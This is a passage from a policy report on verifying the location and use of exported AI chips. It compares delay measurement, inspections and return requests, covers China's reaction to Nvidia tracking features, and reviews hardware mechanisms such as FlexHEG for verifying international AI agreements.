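To choose between physical inspections and delay measurement, the two methods that passed, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios. For every scenario, they modeled both methods' costs and the number of diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement in any scenario.

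The consistency of the result is more impressive than the number of scenarios. Each scenario combines different assumed values, so running more of them can't correct a range of values that is wrong from the start. The result does show that the ranking holds under widely differing assumptions about the inputs, which is useful because hardly anyone has measured them.

The difference in how costs grow probably explains most of it. The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites CSET's range of 39 to 500 landmark servers for the network. At IAPS's estimate of $25,000 a year per server, the network would cost between about $1 million and $12.5 million a year. For a million exported chips, that is about $1 to $12.50 per chip, and covering another chip costs almost nothing. Inspectors have to be paid for every visit. A yearly visit to a site with 1,000 chips would have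 to cost less than $12,500 to be cheaper per chip than the largest network, and flying inspectors in from abroad would use up much of that.

By the same arithmetic, the budget for visiting a site with 100,000 chips is $1.25 million, and checking a sample of a few hundred chips should cost much less. How chips are spread among sites is therefore one of the most important assumptions. Inspections look far better if most exported chips are in a few dozen very large data centers than if thousands of small buyers own them. The number of missing chips found per visit also matters, because inspectors with a good tip could uncover thousands at once, while random visits would mostly find nothing wrong.

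The comparison also depends on what counts as detection. A late or missing reply only gives investigators a lead, and many chips that have not been diverted will also reply late or not at all. If half of one million chips failed to verify, as IAPS's guess about slow connections would imply, following up at $50 per chip would cost $25 million, twice the cost of the largest server network. A model that counts every diverted chip that delay measurement flags as detected, but omits the cost of investigating the other flagged chips, understates the method's cost. Grouping the failures by site would reduce that cost, since chips in one building usually share a connection.

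Finally, comparing the methods requires assuming how often each one catches a smuggler who is trying to evade it, because there is little evidence. The public trials of delay measurement located chips whose owners weren't hiding them. The Super Micro replicas became known because investigators uncovered the scheme, so that case is little help in estimating how many staged inspections have succeeded.

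Feldgoise told Tavenner that delay measurement has serious limitations. He also said that location verification could deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know how much it would deter. CSET still considers delay measurement the most viable option and would keep physical inspections as a supplement, mainly to follow up on leads.

### The security objection to CSET's plan

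The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, disputes part of this. According to its article, CSET considered three ways to make a chip sign its replies. Software would be the cheapest and least secure, while hardware would be the most secure but couldn't help with chips already sold. CSET recommended firmware as a compromise. R Street thinks CSET chose firmware only because it was the least bad option, and notes that some controlled chips lack the protected area that firmware signing needs.

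R Street's main worry is that a new network path into that protected area would defeat its purpose, which is to keep customers' data secret. This worry seems overstated, since chips already send signed evidence to outside attestation services. Still, it would be reasonable to require an independent security review of the new firmware before deployment.

Its warning about attacks on the landmark servers is stronger. Someone who flooded the servers with traffic could make thousands of chips fail their checks even though they were in their declared locations, then move some chips while investigators sorted through the false alarms. Physical inspections don't have this weakness, but they require owners to let outsiders handle expensive machines that may hold confidential data.

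### Video checks and random returns

Avellar and Grunewald compared a similar set of methods and rated each on how effective it is, how established it is and how much access it requires. The last column of the table adds CSET's verdict. For return requests, it uses CSET's verdict on mail-in inspections.

| Method | Effectiveness | How established | Access required | Meets CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
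| On-site inspection | High | Established | Invasive | Yes |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random return request | High | Novel | Relatively invasive | No |
| Delay measurement | High | Novel | Not invasive | Yes |

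"High" means that a method is hard for three kinds of adversary to evade: well-resourced groups linked to a state, businesses buying through shell companies, and firms set up to broker illegal sales. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. The "high" for delay measurement looks generous, given IAPS's doubts about how well it would work against a hostile state. On-site inspection deserves its rating only with the precautions that Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

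The two studies agree that video is weaker. A camera shows the same stickers an inspector would see, and AI software can now replace a live feed with a synthetic one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. For fixed installations, they want each camera to have its own cryptographic identity and be in view of another camera. These measures make video harder to fake, but they don't help an auditor recognize a convincing replica in genuine footage.

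They disagree about return requests. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a central registry and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check each chip and send it back, and the government could lend owners replacements in the meantime. If a chip arrived late or not at all, BIS would investigate or visit the site.

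The short deadline is supposed to show that the chip was already in the country. But a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an organized smuggler could bring back a few requested chips in time. Doing this repeatedly for randomly chosen chips would be expensive and risky, particularly with customs checks in both directions. Embassy staff would also have to recognize a replica or a chip with a swapped serial number, which is the same problem inspectors face. With the right equipment, they could do so by powering up the chip and requesting attestation. CSET's doubts about security seem reasonable for a small number of requests, but Avellar and Grunewald's optimism seems more justified for a large, continuing program.

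Such a program would burden owners very little if it were spread widely. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of failures. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips would replace nine a year. Asking that site for 60 chips would be almost seven times as disruptive. Asking for 300 from a registry of a million would affect 0.03 percent of the chips.

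Spreading the requests also gives a direct estimate of how much diversion there is, which none of the other methods offers. If 15 of 300 randomly chosen chips never came back and BIS found no innocent explanation, around 5 percent of the registered chips would probably be missing. Current estimates of smuggling depend on a guess about what share investigators have detected. Random returns could replace that guess with a measurement, though only for chips in the registry. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

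### Timing first, visits where something looks wrong

Avellar and Grunewald think officials should combine several methods. In their scheme, delay measurement runs continuously as the first check, and video inspections or walkthroughs periodically confirm the results. BIS or an auditor visits in person when an export is especially risky or when the measured delays look wrong.

Physical inspections and delay measurement complement each other because they fail in different ways. A replica chip can fool an inspector who only reads labels, but it cannot pass a timed challenge. When a reply arrives late, an inspector can find out whether the chip was diverted or just has a poor connection, which more timing measurements may not settle.

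The value of the scheme depends on how often honest sites fail the timing check. Suppose owners have diverted chips from 50 of 1,000 foreign sites, and the timing check flags all 50.

| Share of honest sites flagged | Sites to visit | Visits that find diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 145 | 1 in 3 |
| 50% | 525 | 1 in 10 |
| No timing check, every site visited | 1,000 | 1 in 20 |

If the timing check produces few false alarms, it makes most inspection visits unnecessary. At the failure rate IAPS feared, it eliminates only about half of them. Placing landmark servers close to honest customers could therefore reduce false alarms and save enough on inspections to cover the cost of the servers.

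Even the less favorable result would improve on current practice. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had "no idea" which exported chips it should investigate first.

### What BIS can afford

BIS has always had to be selective about where it sends people. Transformer wrote that its "extremely constrained" resources had made it almost impossible to stop the smuggling. The requested budget increase from $191 million to $450 million would help a great deal. If a visit abroad cost $20,000, inspecting 1,000 sites once would cost $20 million, which is more than a tenth of the 2025 budget but less than a tenth of the increase.

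Finding qualified people may be harder than finding the money. If the ten new employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate only did inspections, and each inspected one foreign site a week for 48 weeks, they could visit 480 sites a year. That would be enough for the 145 visits in the example above but not for the 525. Inspectors would also need the technical training to run an attestation check and recognize a replica. BIS's other work is growing too, because exporters now need licenses to ship advanced chips to five more countries.

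Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors, accredited by BIS, to do much of the inspection work. No accreditation system exists yet, and setting one up would require close cooperation with companies. But according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the Commerce Department is focusing more on enforcement and engaging less with industry. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) treats the Megaspeed case as a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers after Nvidia put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025.

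McGuire's warning applies most strongly to companies that check their own sales. An outside auditor has less to gain from a sale, but one chosen and paid by the chip owner still has a reason not to look closely. BIS could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, collecting their fees from exporters, and having its own staff repeat a small random sample of their inspections.

Detection also needs to lead to penalties. CNAS noted in 2025 that smuggling US technology to China had rarely resulted in criminal or civil penalties. An inspector's report of missing chips is useful in court only if BIS can establish who moved them. Even then, the people responsible may be beyond the reach of US law, as Chang was when prosecutors announced the Super Micro case.

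More staff wouldn't guarantee access either. US inspectors can enter a foreign data center only if its owner and the local government allow it. Exporters can make the owner's consent a condition of sale, but they can't secure the government's consent that way. Verifying the location of H200s that are now legal in China would require Beijing to let American inspectors into Chinese data centers, or at least tolerate chips that respond to American timing servers.

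## China's response to location verification in American chips

China's internet regulator objected to location tracking in American AI chips months before Nvidia announced any. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. It cited US calls for tracking features as one reason. Chinese companies then bought almost none of the chips. The episode is the best evidence so far of how a rival government reacts to US verification technology, but Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and that motive is hard to separate from its objection to tracking.

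### What the regulator alleged

The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the CAC's statement in full. The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It ordered Nvidia to explain the security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting materials. The state news agency Xinhua repeated the points about tracking and remote shutdown in *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

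The CAC named no experts and described no technical evidence. Its claim about tracking had some basis, because a small team already had a rudimentary location check working on an H100, which is from the same Hopper generation as the H20. But calling the technology "mature" was an exaggeration, since Nvidia's own monitoring service still couldn't attest Hopper chips in May 2026. There was no public evidence for the claim about remote shutdown. On that subject, the Chip Security Act, introduced two months earlier, called only for a study of ways to modify stolen chips.

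An Nvidia spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The denial answers the allegation about shutdown better than the one about tracking, because a chip can reveal its location without giving anyone access or control.

A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put Nvidia's largest likely fine at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was a much bigger threat. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, failed one in May 2023, less than two months after it began. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. According to Geopolitechs, Nvidia could well face a review too if Washington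 kept promoting location verification and the company failed to satisfy the CAC. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times said similar investigations could extend to other American chips.

Commentators linked to state media continued to press Nvidia. Meng Fanzhe, a commentary editor at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, posted a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" on a WeChat account. InnovationAus' *Nvidia must provide ‘security proofs’ to regain trust* reported its demand for "convincing security proofs". News outlets around the world said *People's Daily* had published the commentary, but according to China Media Project, it never appeared in the newspaper. On WeChat, it carried less authority but could spread faster.

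Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with state television, then claimed that a hardware backdoor allowed remote shutdown (The Express Tribune, *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*). It also complained that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly (Law, 2025, *NVIDIA H20 Chips “Unsafe”, Says Chinese State Media*). Those complaints are unrelated to tracking, which suggests that the account was trying to discourage purchases on any available ground.

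### What happened to purchases

Nvidia had expected strong demand. Days before the summons, Reuters reported that the company had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*.

By mid-August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest against using the chip for government or national security work by state enterprises or private companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

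Three Chinese agencies coordinated to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, the Financial Times reported. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing H20 orders until the government finished a national security review, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. The industry ministry repeated the CAC's message in talks with technology executives (Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*).

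In September the CAC extended its instructions to the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. The agency told ByteDance and Alibaba to end their tests and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

H20 sales stayed close to zero. In late August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in its fiscal third quarter if "geopolitical" issues went away, Fortune (2025) reported. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress put H20 sales for that quarter at about $50 million, or 1 to 2.5 percent of the estimate. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. Some of the uncertainty also came from Washington, which had announced that it would take 15 percent of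 the proceeds but had not yet published a regulation to do so.

### Security fears and the wish to promote Chinese chips

According to the Financial Times, Beijing's campaign began after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick angered senior Chinese officials with a remark they found insulting. He told CNBC on July 15 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". Regulators then looked for ways to restrict the H20. If this account is right, the tracking proposals gave officials a justification for restrictions they already wanted. This justification was useful because companies that ignored the CAC's security instructions risked substantial fines.

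The security concern may still be sincere. China reviewed Micron two years before Lutnick's interview. On July 21, 2025, its Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control them remotely. The ministry suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most confidential posts, which also supported China's industrial policy.

The H200 is a better test of whether fear of hidden tracking or shutdown explains China's response, because it belongs to the same generation as the H20 and should have raised the same fears. Washington eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026. By July, Chinese officials had told companies that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training AI models but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile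 up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a report of this guidance and says total approvals could be fewer than 200,000 chips.

This division does little to protect against tracking, because a chip can reveal its location whichever task it performs. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since Chinese chips are more competitive in inference but have yet to match the H200's capabilities, which are especially useful for training.

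The first deliveries under Beijing's case-by-case import licenses went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. That was 48 times its H20 sales a year earlier. Between those two quarters, a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act and Nvidia released its monitoring software. If fear of location verification had been the main obstacle, sales should have fallen, although Beijing may have accepted more risk for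 a chip it needed more.

Buyers have also shown little sign of worry about location verification. Buyers of smuggled chips have the most to lose from a chip that reports its location, yet by the end of October 2026, unofficial sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow.

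| Chinese measure | Does fear of tracking or shutdown explain it? | Does promotion of Chinese chips explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summons over the H20, July 2025 | Yes | Partly |
| Strongest guidance against government and security uses, August 2025 | Yes | Partly |
| Request to avoid all Nvidia chips, August 2025 | Partly | Yes |
| End to RTX Pro 6000D orders, September 2025 | Partly | Yes |
| H200 for training, Chinese chips preferred for inference, 2026 | No | Yes |

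Security fears probably explain the form of the summons and the tighter limits on government work. The wish to promote Chinese chips better explains the limits on commercial purchases. The two motives partly overlap, because a government that depends on foreign chips can lose its supply. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes Beijing as wary of American control over that supply, which Washington can exercise through export licenses without tracking the chips.

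On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason, so the halt doesn't support either explanation.

### Hidden trackers and the defense bill

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had put tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Investigators hid the devices in packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The trackers weren't part of any chip, so the report didn't confirm the CAC's allegation about the H20 or contradict Nvidia's denial.

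Nvidia's denial became less reassuring because Chinese buyers now had reason to think that the US government would secretly put tracking equipment in exported computers, even if Nvidia would not. Anyone who tells Beijing that a timed location check is fully disclosed will have to address that precedent.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two related bills into the defense bill. Chow reported that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded by warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains and urging the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Liu was answering all three bills at once, and the statement Chow quotes doesn't mention tracking or backdoors. Beijing seems less troubled by a requirement to locate chips than by laws that would stop it from getting chips or the equipment to make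 them.

Nvidia's requirement of November 30, 2026, could revive the security dispute. It is unclear whether Chinese cloud companies with licensed H200s have to install Fleet Intelligence. If they do, an American company would be locating chips inside Chinese data centers, much as the CAC feared. Otherwise, those H200s would not be checked under the requirement.

### Importers in other countries

Other governments whose countries import American chips have less reason than China to fear the controls and more to gain from cooperating with them. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips from the country would need a permit. This gives Malaysia its own record of chips leaving the country without requiring the chips to send messages to American servers. That November, the US Commerce Department approved sales of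 up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided the companies met strict security and reporting requirements. The deals suggest that Gulf buyers will accept substantial monitoring to get chips they can't easily get elsewhere.

Cloud companies have objected more to losing customers than to being monitored. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told foreign providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one response as "It will definitely hurt business." Richard Rudometkin, the reseller with a hub in Malaysia, was by contrast willing to promise to use Nvidia's software. Two reactions are too few to establish how the industry feels, but they fit the incentives, because a limit on Chinese business can cost an honest provider half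 its revenue and monitoring costs it little.

### Can a rival rely on a tool that began as an export control?

China's reaction supports a wider argument that rival states can never share a tool that one of them first imposed on the other. The argument combines four claims, and the problems they raise have different remedies.

| Claim | Mainly about | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may hide other functions | Design | Inspectable code and limits on the messages a chip can exchange |
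| One side holds the keys and servers | Design | Separate or jointly run servers, and keys that neither side can copy |
| It covers only one side's chips | Politics | Each side fits its own chips |
| It is associated with containment | Politics | Reciprocal obligations and benefits |

### Hidden functions

People outside China also worry about hidden functions in chips. Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, compared a built-in vulnerability to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold, according to Windows Central. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that summoning a company over security followed international practice.

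Inspectable code removes part of the concern, but the code Nvidia already publishes is for an agent that runs on the server, and inspectors can't use it to check the firmware inside the chip. Nvidia could let Chinese engineers read the firmware's source code, compile it themselves and compare the result with what their chips are running. The circuits are harder to check because an H100 has 80 billion transistors, and inspectors would have to take sample chips apart and compare them with design files that Nvidia considers among its most valuable secrets.

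Limiting the messages may be more practical. China could put its own computer between the chips and the outside network, and let through only challenges and signatures of a fixed length. With a typical 64-byte signature, a chip that answered 100 challenges a day and secretly used every byte to leak data could send only about 2.3 megabytes a year. That is enough to leak an encryption key, but leaking a large AI model would take many thousands of years.

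A challenge could also be a coded command to shut down, since challenges look like random numbers. To prevent this, the Chinese computer could combine each challenge with a random number of its own, using a hash function, a calculation whose output nobody can steer toward a chosen value. It would pass only the output to the chip for signing, then send the signature and its own number to the landmark server, which could repeat the calculation and check the reply. The owner still couldn't prepare an answer in advance, because the output would also depend on the server's unpredictable challenge.

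None of this would stop a hidden function that acts without a command, such as on a set date. But that risk exists in any foreign chip, including Micron's memory chips, which failed China's review even though no one had proposed tracking them. A simple timed check therefore gives Beijing little new reason to suspect American hardware.

### Keys and servers

In every current proposal, one side holds the cryptographic keys and servers, and China would have no independent way to detect a false result.

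The United States and China could each use their own landmark servers, because a server needs only its own clock to calculate how far away a chip could be. They then wouldn't have to agree on whose servers to trust, but each would have to let the other place servers near its data centers. IAPS has already raised the concern that Chinese agencies could interfere with American servers inside China, and the Pentagon would presumably worry about Chinese servers in Virginia.

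Trusting the chips' private keys would be the harder part for China. Suppose the United States declares 10,000 chips at a site in Virginia and then secretly moves them. If the manufacturer kept copies of the chips' private keys, ordinary computers in Virginia could use them to answer China's challenges on time. A chip that generates its own key and never releases it would prevent this, but China would have to trust that the American company that built the chip had designed it that way. Inspectors could instead attach a sealed device with a Chinese key to each server. This would verify only the device's location, so they would also need proof that nobody had separated it from the chip. Designers of hardware for mutual verification are working on this problem, among others.

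### Coverage of only one side's chips

Neither the Chip Security Act nor Nvidia's requirement covers chips inside the United States. If an agreement used the present system, Washington would learn where some of China's chips were without Beijing learning anything about American data centers.

China's purchasing policy is making American location verification less useful even to Washington, because American servers cannot locate the Huawei chips that Chinese companies use in place of H200s. If Beijing succeeds in replacing foreign chips, the system will eventually cover only a small part of China's computing power.

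Each country could build location verification into its own chips. The timing calculation is the same for any processor with a protected key and a network connection, so Huawei could adopt the method without Nvidia's products. But the United States would then be the suspicious party, because it would have to rely on Huawei's keys to know where China's chips were, and it has restricted Huawei's network equipment for years over fears of espionage. The political decision would be harder than the technical work, since both governments would have to open their data centers to measurement. The measurements would also miss any chips that a government had not declared.

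### Association with containment

The link Beijing draws between location verification and containment also appears in US policy. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan says that denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing is "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security", and directly afterward it recommends exploring location verification. Making the code open to inspection would not change why Washington wanted the tool.

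Chinese companies bought $2.4 billion of Hopper products in one quarter under American license conditions, so an association with the United States doesn't prevent trade when the product is good enough. Relying on an American tool for evidence of American compliance would be a much larger step for China, because if the evidence were false, China might limit its own AI development while the United States secretly continued.

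Reciprocal terms could weaken the association. If the United States accepted the same checks at home, or let China buy more chips whose location it could verify, China would have a reason to help make the system work. The Chip Security Act leaves room for looser controls, but it was written to keep chips out of China, so Chinese buyers are unlikely to benefit much. Earlier monitoring tools that began under one government offer some evidence on whether such associations fade.

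The AI talks of 2026 indicate how much cooperation the two governments were offering. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control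 of military SI* (2026). Knowing where a chip is would not help either side check any of these commitments.

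## Hardware designed for international AI agreements, and how its progress compares

Under an agreement to limit AI development, the United States and China would each need to know what the other's chips were computing, and would have to assume that the other might use state resources to cheat. Researchers have been designing hardware for this purpose since about 2023. Some prototypes exist, but nobody has deployed the hardware at scale.

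### What each side would check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the task in detail. They deal only with large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. An agreement might require safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, or ban training runs above a certain size. Each government would declare its large data centers and what it used them for, and the other would then check that:

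- the declared work happened as described, for example that a model came from the declared data and program;
- this work followed the rules;
- the declared data centers did no other large-scale work;
- nobody was hiding a large data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others does little good. Location verification helps only in the search for hidden data centers, by showing whether known chips have left their declared sites.

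Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program partly because its early safeguards relied heavily on routine inspections of particular facilities.

According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the main challenges for AI agreements include the difficulty of proving that something didn't happen and the tradeoff between transparency and security. A company can show its records of one training run, but no record proves that it did no others. The more an inspector sees to rule out other runs, the greater the risk to secrets such as a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

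Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a partial answer because they show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They remain "egregiously expensive" for AI, according to *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP). This is one reason most proposals depend on special hardware.

Negotiators would also have to decide how many chips are few enough to ignore. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes one approach, a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors would have to verify all computing above it. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold could work indefinitely, because better chips and algorithms let less hardware do the same prohibited work.

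### Chips that report on themselves

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* grew out of a workshop in August 2024. It describes four mechanisms that designers could build into AI hardware: location verification, signed reports of what a chip has computed, checks on which chips are working together, and licenses that a chip needs to run normally.

To produce the signed reports, protected meters would record a chip's activity, for example by counting clock cycles, and the chip would sign the totals with its private key. An inspector could then check the signatures and add the totals from many chips to see whether a training run had exceeded a limit.

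Working out what kind of computing a chip has done is harder. Training a large model usually keeps many chips running near full speed and produces a recognizable pattern of traffic between them, but an owner could add pointless calculations to disguise the training. It is harder still to check, without seeing the data, that a training set contains nothing useful for building weapons.

An owner could also leave some chips out of the totals, so inspectors need to know which chips worked together. One design ties chips into a fixed group, with fast connections inside the group and only slow ones to the outside. Another makes each chip check the cryptographic identity of other chips before exchanging data, and limits how many it can connect to. A few tampered chips could defeat either design by bridging groups. Developers are also getting better at training models over slow connections, which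 makes such limits less effective.

Offline licensing would let a regulator stop a chip as well as observe it. A license allows a chip to do a set amount of computing, after which the chip slows down or stops until it receives another license. Each license names one chip and has a higher number than the last, so an owner can't copy it to a second chip or reuse it. Whoever issued the licenses could shut down another country's AI industry, so a rival would presumably insist on shared control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers a mechanism that needs several signatories and reports that no prototype exists. One open question is what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond.

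All these mechanisms rely on evidence from a chip that the suspected government controls and its own companies may have designed. Baker and colleagues expect built-in features to give the most detailed view of a chip's work but doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security features. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished circuit, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

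### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the checking to a separate processor. David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) developed the original concept, and ARIA commissioned a three-part study of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, or a small group of them, in an enclosure with a small computer called a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

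A guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design without revealing a chipmaker's main secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, and following the majority when they disagree, to protect against hidden functions. In an agreement, one might be American, one Chinese and one from a third country.

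Petrie and Aarne also show how the system could count the arithmetic operations that went into a model, a common measure of the size of a training run:

1. Each AI chip restarts, which clears any earlier results from its memory.
2. Its guarantee processor sets a counter to zero and adds to it as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor attaches a log of every count it knows about.
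4. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished model leaves the data center, a guarantee processor signs a certificate based on the log.

The log keeps a separate count for each chip to avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when the two had performed 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

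A developer might try to get around a limit by splitting a large training run into several small ones and bringing the result of each into the next as "new data". To prevent this, the guarantee processors could block outside data until an auditor had confirmed its source, or delay its use for several months. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten runs and nine waits to reach 10²⁷ operations, which would take more than two years.

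The parties could change the rules if enough of them signed an update. If five governments held signing keys and an update needed four signatures, no single government could change the rules or block a change. With Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, one American company runs the service that evaluates the results.

The enclosure is probably the hardest part to build. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest US rating for physical security, but these protect small cryptographic processors, and an enclosure for AI chips would have to let out far more heat. It is also unclear whether the existing devices would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest beginning with tamper-evident enclosures, which don't stop an attacker but show signs of tampering that an inspector can find. Such enclosures may be enough for an agreement that allows inspections.

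Even a perfect FlexHEG system could not determine whether someone searching for weaknesses in a computer network wants to fix them or exploit them. It also could not control chips without an enclosure, so the signatories would still have to monitor factories and look for secret stockpiles.

### Checking chips from the outside

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could carry out all four checks if fully developed. One layer consists of security features built into the chips. Two others use external devices: network taps, which record data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

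Devices outside the chip avoid much of the need to trust it, and engineers could add some of them to existing data centers. Analog sensors, for example, would measure the power a data center uses. Inspectors would rerun random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides had secured, then compare the power the declared work should need with the power measured. An unexplained surplus could mean that the chips had also done something else. The method is imprecise, and catching smaller violations might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors.

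Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them soonest. They work best when a violation involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees, and AI is already taking over much of the work that once needed large teams.

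Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have since designed a network tap for the edge of a data center. All traffic passes through a gateway that overwrites unused fields in each packet and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so the owner can't hide messages in those fields or in the timing. The gateway computes hashes of the contents, which are short numbers that would change if the data did, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there rerun the declared work and compare the results without showing the data to the inspectors.

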